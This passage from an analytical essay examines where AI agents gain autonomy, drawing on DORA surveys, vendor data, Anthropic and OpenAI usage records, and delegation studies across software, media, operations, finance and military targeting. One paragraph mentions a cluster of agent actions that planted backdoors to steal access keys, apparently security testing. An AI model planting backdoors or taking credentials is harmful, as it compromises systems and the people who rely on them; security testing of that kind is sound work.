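Attribution is how clearly a loss can be traced to the action. The score multiplies the other factors by irreversibility, so an action that only reads a file scores zero. The score ranked coding runs by danger only somewhat better than chance, at 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, controls based on this approach, such as human review or a sandbox before risky actions, cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent across 1,000 recorded coding runs. Insurers have no claim histories for agents yet, so the researchers calculated hypothetical losses with their own rules, and the 72 percent figure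 depends on those rules.

### A faulty release to 1 percent of users

Suppose an online shop takes 100 orders a minute, and an agent's change to the payment code double-charges one customer in ten. The shop's monitoring raises an alarm after six double charges, and engineers then need 30 minutes to find the cause and roll the change back. The table compares three ways of releasing the change.

| Release | Time until the alarm | Double charges before the alarm | Double charges after the alarm | Total |
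|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 36 seconds | 6 | 300 | 306 |
| To 1 percent of users until the alarm | 60 minutes | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| To 1 percent for 30 minutes, then to everyone | 30 minutes 18 seconds | 6 | 300 | 306 |

Releasing to 1 percent of users reduces the harm by a factor of 34 rather than 100, because the alarm goes off only after six double charges, however many users have the change. The smaller release reduces harm only during the half hour after the alarm. That benefit disappears if the shop extends the release after 30 minutes, when the small group has produced only about three double charges. Rarer faults take much longer to detect. If the change affected one order in 1,000, the small group would take 100 hours to produce six double charges, and a shop that waited only a day would probably release the fault to everyone.

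The rollback stops the double charging, but the shop still has to refund nine customers. Other faults would do more damage even with the new version limited to the same 1 percent. If the new version wrote wrong dates to a database that both versions use, the old version would keep reading them after the rollback. If a single order caused the new version to delete a shared table, everyone would lose that table.

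Containment makes a mistake less serious without making it less frequent. This could determine how many people can use an agent, according to Marc Brooker's argument in *It's time to be right* (2026). Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, expects agents' defects to limit their use more than their capabilities do, and he sorts defects by frequency and seriousness. Where defects are frequent but harmless, people can use agents for work that doesn't need to be good, such as small experiments. Where they are rare but serious, only experts benefit much, because someone has to review and debug the result. Better containment would therefore open the work to more people even if the agent made just as many mistakes. Brooker calls his argument a hypothesis and offers no data on who uses agents for what.

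### DORA's surveys

Engineers developed these methods for human programmers, who write code more slowly than AI does. DORA has tracked what happens as AI speeds programmers up. It measures throughput, which is how many changes reach users and how quickly, and instability, which combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned and made in response to an incident.

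In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput and 7.2 percent higher instability. In the 2025 survey, which nearly 5,000 people answered in June and July, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with higher instability. People who used AI more also rated their code quality higher. DORA's explanation is that AI helps individuals write code, but the testing and release processes around them haven't adapted to the larger number of changes. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvements in the survey were real but not huge.

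DORA also tested whether speed makes up for instability, since a faster team can repair its mistakes faster, and found no sign that it does. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout, and heavier use of AI did not weaken the association.

The survey offers limited evidence about agents. In mid-2025, 61 percent of respondents had never let AI work in the background without direct supervision, so the results mostly concern chatbots and suggested lines of code. Respondents also reported for themselves how much they relied on AI, trusted it and turned to it, and DORA compared people at one point in time, so it describes its results as comparisons rather than effects.

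The measure of instability also can't show whether containment is failing. The shop in the example would record one failed release whether it double-charged nine customers or 306. Higher instability could mean that more mistakes get through, or that teams withdraw more of them early. The harm to products makes the first explanation more likely, but the number of users affected by each failure would be a much better measure.

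Containment was far from perfect for human code too. The typical respondent reported that 8 to 16 percent of changes degraded the service enough to need repair. Only 57 percent said they usually restored service within a day, so many companies would take longer than the half hour in the shop example.

The 2025 report describes a pilot at Adidas in which teams with loosely coupled software and fast feedback became 20 to 30 percent more productive with AI. Teams whose work was tightly coupled to the company's central business software, and who got slower feedback, saw little or no benefit. This result fits both the prediction about error structure and the verification account, because coupling and feedback speed varied together. The pilot also measured productivity, which may rise without any increase in autonomy.

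A newer publication, DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), predicts that most organisations will go through a temporary period of lower productivity and stability, as developers spend time checking AI's code and testing and approval catch up with the volume. DORA considers automated tests and frequent merging key to recovering from this dip. Its sample calculation assumes that the share of failed changes rises from 5 to 6 percent, which costs $344,000 in downtime, as InfoQ (2026) reports. This increase is a planning assumption, not a measurement. If a company also releases twice as many changes, the same increase gives it 2.4 times as many failures as before.

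### Measurements from companies' systems

Several firms that sell tools to software teams have published data from their customers' systems, which don't depend on anyone's memory. The most worrying data come from Faros. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* links AI to 54 percent more bugs per developer in its 2026 data, compared with 9 percent in its 2025 data. Incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) rose by 242.7 percent. Developers also merged 16.2 percent more pull requests, so each developer would account for about four times as many incidents as before. The median time in review was more than five times as long, which suggests that human checking had become a bottleneck.

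Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* presents these results as a counterpoint to DORA, which had concluded that good engineering practices protect a team. If Faros is right, the methods described above work less well under AI than DORA believes. But Faros' figures count incidents without measuring how far each one spread, and other things may have changed at companies that were adopting AI quickly.

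More recent data look better. CircleCI, which runs automated tests for other companies, analysed more than 22 million test workflows from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that the success rate on the main branch, the shared version of the code, has recovered from a five-year low. Teams run more checks than they did at the start of the year and repair a broken main branch sooner. But they also have more unfinished work, with activity on separate branches up 40 percent since the first quarter, and most don't deliver any faster.

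These results can both be true, because CircleCI counts mistakes that tests catch, while Faros's incidents are largely mistakes that tests missed. When the number of changes grows quickly, tests can catch more mistakes even as more reach users. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI had written more than half of merged code by the second quarter of 2026, and raises concerns about the size of changes and how often they fail. Faros, CircleCI and DX all have a commercial interest in how companies respond to such numbers.

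Some companies have strengthened their containment of errors in response to their use of AI. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify's developers used AI to more than double the number of changes they merged each month, and how the company then revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

### Slow decay of a design

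All six methods work best on a mistake that comes from a particular change and soon causes a visible problem. But a program's design can also deteriorate through hundreds of changes that each pass every test. Agents may add to this by writing new code where the company already has code for the same purpose. The software firm DesignVerse found that unmanaged agents working on older systems used a company's own code less than 60 percent of the time, according to Constantin (2026) in *'Serious questions' on AI coding drift as agents miss firms' own code*. DesignVerse is itself a vendor, and the figure measures reuse, which is only one part of good design.

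Low reuse can still cause large problems later. Suppose a program needs to convert dates in 100 new places, and agents use the existing function in 60 of them and write a new one in each of the other 40. The program now has 41 date conversion functions, which may all work today. But when the company changes its date format, someone has to find and correct all 41, and missing one produces the same kind of silent mistake that spoiled the migration. The company can't fix this by withdrawing a single faulty release, and restoring a version from before the decay would also remove months of useful work.

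In a 2026 publication, DORA warns that running software costs far more than building it, and that code produced without proper oversight can become a long-term burden. The figures from Faros and CircleCI don't show how large that burden is, because they count bugs, incidents and test results rather than the effort of changing the same program years later. If agents make designs worse, they will also make errors harder to contain, since tests, isolation and rollback all depend on engineers knowing which parts of a program rely on which others.

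## Deployment records in code, media and operations

Engineers can contain many of an agent's mistakes. The most direct evidence on whether companies let agents work alone where mistakes are contained comes from the usage records of firms that sell AI models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two such records. One covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions the researchers could follow from start to finish. The other covers the API, through which other companies build Claude into their products. The researchers couldn't tell which API requests belonged to the same job, so they sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending a message) and had Claude classify each one.

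### A million actions scored one at a time

Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Claude classified only 0.8 percent of the actions as irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and 73 percent as having some human involvement. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats 73 percent as an upper bound. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

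Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions.

| Kind of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that systems are running | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 5.2 | 3.6 |
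| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

In the table, autonomy falls as risk rises, partly because the researchers picked examples that were extreme on one scale or the other. Across all the clusters, few scored high on both, but risky work was rare to begin with, so this doesn't show that people withhold autonomy from it. If 5 percent of clusters were high in risk, 30 percent were high in autonomy, and the two were unrelated, only 1.5 percent would be high in both. One cluster that scored high on both involved planting backdoors to steal access keys, and Anthropic suspects that many clusters of this kind were security tests.

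The study's most serious limit for the prediction is that Claude scored each action by itself. Swapping day and month in a customer record would look like a minor, reversible edit, even if sixty later steps built on it. The figure for irreversible actions has the same weakness. If a job takes 50 actions and each has an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, about a third of jobs contain at least one irreversible action. The data are also consistent with a few email agents accounting for most irreversible actions, in which case the share of jobs would be far smaller.

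Sampling by action also gives long jobs more weight. One coding job with 200 actions counts as much as 100 customer enquiries that take two actions each, so software's share of jobs is probably well below its share of actions.

A person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If people were warier of work with many dependent steps, they should be more involved in the complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who supervise less closely. The first explanation resembles the model of Demirer and colleagues, in which a person saves time by checking only the end of a chain. A compiler suits such a check because anyone can test it by compiling programs, even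 though its parts depend heavily on each other.

### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code users approve each action by default but can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work that follows one human prompt), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving steps to watching the work and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

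The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. This growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

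Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) followed in June and covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. At that average, an experienced user interrupts about once in 110 actions, but can also look at the work each time a turn ends. In the 100-step migration, a check every ten steps achieved most of the possible savings, so checking at the end of each turn may be close to sensible, though the study doesn't show how often users do it.

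In Anthropic's study, recovery depended partly on the user's knowledge of the subject. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test or a complaint from the user, novices got at least part of what they wanted 60 percent of the time, while people with intermediate or greater knowledge did so about 80 percent of the time. The comparison held the kind of work and its estimated value constant. The rates that Rahman and colleagues measured may therefore understate recovery in supervised work. However, Anthropic relied on a model to read each transcript and couldn't see whether the code failed later.

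### Usage shares across providers

Anthropic's customers may not be typical, so other companies' records are a useful check. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compares usage shares from several providers and adds a new source, a collection of 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The table shows the shares for three groups of occupations.

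| Source | Computing and mathematics | Arts, design and entertainment | Office and administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot, 2024 | 6.5% | 7.4% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | 36.6% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| Claude chatbot, November 2025 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude API, November 2025 | 51.7% | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| OpenRouter (access to many models), 2025 | 58.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% |
| Comet (browser agent), 2025 | 30.4% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
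| Downloads of MCP tools, 2024–26 | 92.0% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Computing and mathematical occupations employ only 1.8 percent of the world's workers, so they are overrepresented in all of these records. The shares aren't strictly comparable, since some count conversations and others count text or downloads. Developers also download MCP tools more than other people do, and the share of computing tools was about ten percentage points lower on Smithery, a registry that records uses rather than downloads. In Comet, an agent that can act on websites, computing had a smaller share than in ChatGPT, which suggests that a product's audience matters as much as its ability to act.

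The error-structure prediction implies that AI autonomy should spread readily in arts and entertainment, because a bad picture or song usually spoils nothing else. These fields made up about 10 percent of chatbot use but almost none of the tool downloads. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because a model can write a slogan without any tools, and a company that publishes the slogan unread has given the model a great deal of autonomy.

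Tools that change something, such as by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein also rated each occupation's stakes by how strongly workers said their decisions affected others. These ratings explained only about 3 percent of the variation in how many such tools each occupation had. In high-stakes occupations, tools mostly handled less serious parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, could process an image but not authorise a prescription. Agents can therefore be used early in a high-stakes occupation while people still make its high-stakes decisions. Stein notes, though, that an agent's autonomy depends on how its users configure it, which tool counts don't measure.

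The API records don't show a steady rise in automation either. Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) summarised a report in which 77 percent of companies' API use followed automation patterns, where the user hands over a task instead of working on it with Claude. In its March report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) found that this share had fallen sharply. This may be because Claude Code, where users often stay involved, had come to make up much of the sampled traffic.

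### Why software came first

Contained errors may be one reason for software's lead, since an agent's code normally affects nobody until someone merges it. But part of this containment comes from product design. GitHub's cloud agent can't merge its own changes, as the software vendor TinyFish points out in a newsletter. By default, a project's automated workflows also don't run on the agent's changes until someone approves them, but administrators can turn this requirement off. Companies can therefore adjust some of the containment to suit how they want to use agents, so contained errors may be a result of autonomy as well as a cause.

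AI companies mostly cite easy checking as the explanation. Anthropic notes that people can test, compare and review software before releasing it, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Microsoft, in an article on how people and agents divide work, argues that tests let coding agents check their own work without a person, and that delegation stalls without such feedback. It adds that if a company hands over other work too early, quality problems "compound silently". In this account, poor checking allows errors to compound, which makes the verification and error-structure explanations hard to separate. Both companies sell coding agents, and neither tested the explanation.

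OpenAI's records allow a better test. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of each person's AI-generated text came from Codex, an agent OpenAI first built for programmers, rather than from ChatGPT. At outside companies, the share was 26.8 percent for the average engineer, 15.2 percent for data analysts and similar staff, and 1.9 percent for people in legal roles. Nearly every explanation predicts this order.

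Inside OpenAI, engineers adopted Codex first, but other teams followed within months. In January 2026, engineers already used Codex for more than half of their AI-generated text, while the legal and recruiting teams hardly used it. Those teams reached about 20 percent by early April and about 75 percent within another month. Legal mistakes didn't become more contained in April, nor did legal work become much easier to check, but OpenAI had been holding training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex, and the product was improving. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined adoption, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. But in June, Codex produced 99.8 percent of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output inside OpenAI, compared with 63.3 percent at other organisations and 16.5 percent among individual users.

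This supports the explanation that software came first because the builders of agents were their own first users. In an earlier Anthropic study, the company's staff likewise reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work. If this explanation is right, other fields should catch up once suitable products and habits spread, even if the structure of their errors stays the same. Recent growth fits this. OpenAI reports that since February, weekly Codex users at its enterprise customers have grown 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and in recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. Most of these fields started from very low numbers, so the growth rates are a poor guide to current use. By June, knowledge workers outside software made up only about 20 percent of more than five million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool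 for everyone* (2026).

Agent use grew much faster in legal work than in marketing, even though legal mistakes are harder to check for and usually more serious. This is some evidence against both the error-structure and the verification accounts of where people start using agents. It is weak evidence about autonomy, because a lawyer who reads every clause that Codex drafts still counts as a user. Judging by the records so far, habit and product design explain a good deal about who uses agents, while easy checking remains a plausible reason why programmers can supervise them so lightly.

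### Translation, articles and advertising

In media work, the records have to distinguish how much an AI system decides from whether anyone checks the result. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) scored the autonomy in conversations from 1 to 5, according to what Claude produced. Translation scored among the lowest, and apps, websites and games among the highest. The scale measures how much a task leaves to Claude's judgment, and the original text largely determines a translation. A company could therefore publish a thousand translated product labels without reading any of them and still get a low score. So translation's low score doesn't contradict the prediction, even though a mistranslated sentence usually harms less of the surrounding work than a faulty function in an app. The scores don't show whether companies let AI do local work that is hard to check.

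How autonomously Claude works depends partly on the product. The median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. People who use Claude Code may differ from people who chat, and its sessions run more often on the best models. But when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model across all kinds of output, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher for autonomy.

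A newsroom that prompts an agent only once may still have someone edit the finished article. Errors can also spread beyond the article. If an agent gets a company's profit wrong in a short item, the other items on the page are unaffected, but other outlets may repeat the figure and investors may trade on it. An editor can correct the item within minutes, but the correction may not reach everyone who used the figure.

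Advertising has become more automated. Sales and outreach work at least doubled its share of sampled API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic describes this work as including drafting emails to strangers, researching potential buyers and adding details to customer records. A clumsy email can't be taken back, but it annoys only one recipient, whereas a wrong entry in the customer records can spoil every later email that relies on it. "Marketing" is therefore too broad a category for testing whether error compounding predicts where autonomy spreads, even though most individual advertisements are harmless.

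Music is a clearer case of local errors, because a listener can skip a bad track and no other track gets worse. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reported that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. They account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, partly because Deezer labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. These figures fit the prediction that AI gains autonomy early where failures do little harm, though they don't show how many uploaders listened to their tracks before uploading them.

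However, some of the harm extends beyond the tracks themselves. In 2025, up to 85 percent of the streams of these tracks were fraudulent. If musicians are paid from a shared pool, fake streams of one track take money from the other musicians. This loss comes from the payment system and would occur even if the track were flawless.

### When harmless items overload a shared filter

Separate items can also do damage together if they all pass through the same reviewers. Suppose an editorial desk can check 100 articles a day and receives 90, of which 2 percent contain a serious mistake. The desk reads them all and, if it is careful, catches every mistake. If AI raises the number of articles to 300 a day and the error rate stays the same, the desk must either publish 200 unread, about four of them with serious mistakes, or let a backlog build up that also delays good articles by people who never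 used AI.

The articles are independent of each other, but they all rely on the same desk. The effect is similar to an overloaded server, where old requests crowd out new ones. It can occur even when AI makes fewer mistakes than people do.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, had this problem in 2026. Its monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", according to its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. Submissions still rose by about 4 percent in October, to 42,152, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). The cap doesn't affect anyone who submits one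 or two papers a month, so it can do little to slow the growth if it comes from many such people.

A weak paper is a fairly local error because readers can ignore it, but a limit on everyone's submissions also affects productive researchers whose papers are sound. Deezer has an easier task, because it can label a track and leave it out of recommendations without judging its quality. Filters that need more work to sort each item will probably fail sooner as volume grows.

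Similar overload occurs inside companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes what some staff call "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a colleague sends to the IT team. The sender spends a few seconds, but each recipient may need more than ten minutes to understand the message. Sending it to 60 people can therefore take up more than ten hours of staff time, even if every sentence is correct.

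Anthropic found that by August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*) reports that 80 percent of delays in the company's Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

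OpenAI's staff are in a similar position. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week in June, nearly 29 percent of the company's own Codex users had at least five agents running at once at some point, while about two thirds of users at outside organisations never ran more than one at a time. People running that many agents can't supervise every step, so autonomy may grow simply because they run out of attention. Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools that monitor their agents, which helps if the tools direct attention to the jobs where mistakes would spread. If people instead skip whatever takes longest to read, they may leave unchecked the long chains of work in which errors are hardest to find.

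### Customer service, IT, logistics and finance

Operations work, which keeps a business running from day to day, mixes local and cascading errors more than media work does. Customer service most resembles captioning, because one caller's problem seldom affects the next caller's. Anthropic found that such work, including automated help with payments and bills, was common in API traffic. Its February examples of high autonomy included sorting customer requests. *AI Adoption Deepens as Frontier Firms Scale Codex Workflows* (Morano, 2026) describes an AI assistant at the insurer Travelers that takes customers' first reports of a loss, answers questions about policies and opens claims, in an estimated 100,000 calls a year. These tasks all come before the decision on whether to pay a claim.

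If an AI assistant misreads a rule about flood damage, it may give thousands of callers the same wrong answer, whereas human agents would probably make more varied mistakes. The damage can then be widespread even though no call depends on another. Recorded outcomes mostly concern cost. Nine of the 58 companies in Anthropic's interviews had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, 虎嗅网 reports, but that doesn't show whether customers got better or worse answers.

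In IT, agents have much more freedom to watch systems than to change them. Routine checks that systems were running scored 8.0 for autonomy in the February study, while deploying fixes to live applications scored 4.8. This gap fits the prediction, because a false alarm only wastes an engineer's time, while a bad fix can bring down every program that relies on the system. Risk of harm would explain it equally well, since the fixes also scored much higher for risk. Operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, grew from 14 to 21 percent of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, while fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, according to Anthropic's June study. Neither study measured how quickly agents resolve outages or how often their fixes cause new ones.

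Logistics hardly appears in these records. Stein grouped it with healthcare, public safety, industry and several other fields that together received about 1 percent of downloads. Two things could explain the gap: moving goods is physical work, and a late lorry can delay a warehouse and every delivery after it. AI may instead enter logistics through software that people write with it. In a case from 虎嗅网, a former airport operations manager used AI to build a program that tracks vehicles. The AI then has no autonomy over the daily work, because an ordinary program follows the same rules each time. A mistake in it would affect every vehicle, but the manager can test the program before anyone relies on it.

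Finance is the main exception to the pattern of caution in high-stakes work, with more tools for taking action than Stein would expect given the stakes. The number of public MCP servers (programs that each offer agents a set of tools) with payment functions rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment is hard to reverse. These counts cover available servers and don't measure how much money agents move.

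Actual use appears more cautious. The market workflows that at least doubled their share of Anthropic's API traffic were mostly for monitoring positions, proposing investments and informing traders. The February study did find a cluster of highly autonomous cryptocurrency trading, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

Limiting an agent to an advisory role doesn't stop errors from cascading if people rely on its recommendations. 虎嗅网 reports that a chief investment officer in Anthropic's interviews found that an AI-written financial forecast was based on outdated assumptions. If such a forecast starts with last year's interest rate, the predicted borrowing costs, profits and share price will all be wrong, even if every later calculation is correct. The officer can catch this error by checking the assumptions, but not by checking only the arithmetic.

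### AI-assisted military targeting

AI spread rapidly in war despite the high stakes. Palantir's Maven system, which the US military uses to help select targets, helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Speed is extremely valuable in war, and the people who choose the system are not the ones who suffer most from its errors. If the seriousness of errors alone determined where AI spread, targeting should have been among the last uses, because few mistakes are worse or less reversible than bombing the wrong building.

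Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. If so, the system had little autonomy over the strike itself. The case counts against the idea that high stakes keep AI out of a field, but it leaves open whether cascading errors delay autonomy.

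Even when a human makes the final decision, much of the work before it can go unchecked. Choosing a target involves combining records, identifying a site, judging its military use and ranking it against others. Each step relies on the ones before, so an out-of-date record can lead to a confident recommendation. Press reports list outdated intelligence among the causes of the strike that hit a school in Minab. An officer who sees only the recommendation cannot independently find such a mistake.

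Time also limits how carefully officers can check each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the approvals around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. That may be enough for a site officers have studied for months, but it is very little for one the system proposed that morning. The share of proposals that officers reject, and their reasons, would be better evidence of how much control they have than the rule that a person must approve each strike.

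## Surveys and occupational measures of delegation

Usage records show how far people let agents go, but rarely why they stop them there. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents, interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described an agent that was serving real users or in a pilot. Of the 60 who gave a figure, 68 percent said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 percent said fewer than five. With so few answers, the true share at ten steps or fewer could be anywhere from about 56 to 80 percent.

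### Short chains by design

Most of the interviewed teams deliberately kept their agents' work short and predictable. Sixteen of the 20 fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team kept the agent in a sandbox and tested its changes automatically.

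A ten-step limit prevents most compounding, since an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has a 90 percent chance of completing ten without a mistake. However, the teams' reasons for their limits included hard problems, unpredictable plans and slow responses, and slowness has nothing to do with mistakes. The survey also didn't record whether an agent's mistakes would spread. If agents that process separate items have the same limits as agents that change live systems, whether mistakes spread explains little about where teams set limits.

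The interviews give more detail about containment. An agent that investigates outages, for example, can read a company's live systems but not change them, and it writes a report for an engineer. Where agents can make changes, some teams run rule-based checks in a sandbox before changes reach the live system. Teams also described releasing agents first to their own employees, because mistakes matter less there and an expert is close by. As in software, these companies limited the damage a mistake could do before they granted some autonomy.

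The same interviews support the verification account. Coding agents can compile a program and run its tests, but the insurance agent's builders learn of a mistake only when a payment goes wrong or a patient's approval is late. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74 percent relied on people to check the output.

Builders seem to worry more about reliability than about the law. When asked for their top priority, 38 percent named technical performance, 17 percent compliance and 3 percent governance. These figures cover only agents that reached users, not those abandoned earlier on legal advice, so they seem to be only weak evidence against liability as an explanation for where autonomy spreads.

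The survey closed in October 2025, and half of the interviewed teams named models such as Claude Opus 4.1 or o3, which today's models have far surpassed. Anthropic's records of Claude Code suggest that some coding agents already exceed the ten-step limit. Respondents came from conferences on agents, an online course and professional networks. Pan and colleagues think their results reflect leading practice, so ordinary companies may have given agents even less freedom.

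A repeat of the survey could help distinguish between the explanations. If teams set limits to stop mistakes from compounding, an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes should be allowed about 100 steps, since its chance of a flawless run would still be 90 percent. If they set limits because nobody can check a longer run, a better model should change the limits little except where good tests exist. Pan and colleagues think regular human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice rather than disappear as models improve.

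### Published instructions and model ratings

A survey of 86 agents is too small to compare occupations. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) uses skill files, text files that describe what a routine does, when an agent should use it and how to carry it out. The researchers started with 3.8 million files from public pages on the code-sharing site GitHub and kept 887,568 after removing those that were unreadable, very short, not in English, unrelated to work or duplicated. A program then compared the meaning of each file's description with about 18,000 O*NET tasks. An occupation scores higher the more closely its important tasks resemble the published routines.

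Writing a skill file takes some effort, so it is better evidence of delegation than a single chat. But it doesn't show whether anyone uses the routine or checks the results. A file that has an agent draft replies to refund requests for a person to approve could get the same score as one that has the agent send them. The people who publish skill files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, so a routine for reviewing contracts may come from a programmer rather than a lawyer. The main patterns did reappear in a separate collection of skills from the marketplace of Manus, an agent product.

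The scores follow what AI can technically do more closely than they follow people's use of Claude. Lee and colleagues measured capability by how well each task suits reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method. Their finding supports both the capability account and Wei's argument that such training works best where checking is easy.

The score rises with wages among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with wages among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly paid experts do work that is hard to specify in advance, or have enough independence to avoid writing it down as a routine. More serious mistakes or stricter liability could also lower the score, but the index doesn't measure either.

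*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates what work people could delegate to AI agents, rather than what they actually delegate. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated 18,796 O*NET tasks on a four-level scale, from no meaningful role for an agent to full delegation, in which a person only assigns the task and accepts the result. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2 percent of task time allows at least partial delegation, but only 2.5 percent allows full delegation.

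These figures depend heavily on the rater. Sonnet's ratings alone would put the share with at least partial delegation at 35.3 percent, and Haiku's would put it at 51.4 percent. The published figure is close to Sonnet's because the researchers used the lower rating whenever the models disagreed. Human ratings of 300 tasks agreed well with the combined result, although one of the researchers led the human raters. The index ranks occupations almost exactly as an older measure of exposure does, with a correlation of 0.93. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had stated in advance that a correlation above 0.80 would mean their index added little to the exposure measure.

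Full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. On the fitted curve, a one-hour task is about 60 percent as likely to allow it, and an eight-hour task about 8 percent as likely. Error compounding alone would produce a much gentler decline. An agent with a 40-hour time horizon and a constant hazard rate would complete 87 percent of eight-hour tasks, compared with almost all 12-minute ones. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño attribute the decline to the many steps in long tasks, since one step that needs a person's judgment or signature is enough to rule out full delegation. Very short tasks score low because they are often brief parts of physical or personal work. The models also estimated how long each task takes, so the curve may describe how they rate long tasks better than it describes the tasks themselves.

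The same models recorded four possible barriers: a task may require physical presence, personal trust, access to systems an agent can't normally reach, or a human who is accountable by law, licence or liability. They flagged accountability for 44.8 percent of professionals' work, weighted by importance and frequency, but for only 10.8 percent of clerical work, which has by far the largest share of full delegation. This fits the liability explanation. In office jobs, however, the most common barrier was access, at 64 to 74 percent, and a company can often remove it by giving the agent a login.

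Because one model call produced both the level and the barriers, the link between them may reflect what the models assume about such jobs. The instructions also told the models to judge what is technically feasible, not what the law allows, so it is unclear how accountability could have lowered a rating. No barrier covers the spread of errors, but the researchers could add one by asking whether a mistake in the task would make later work wrong.

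### An index that assumes its answer

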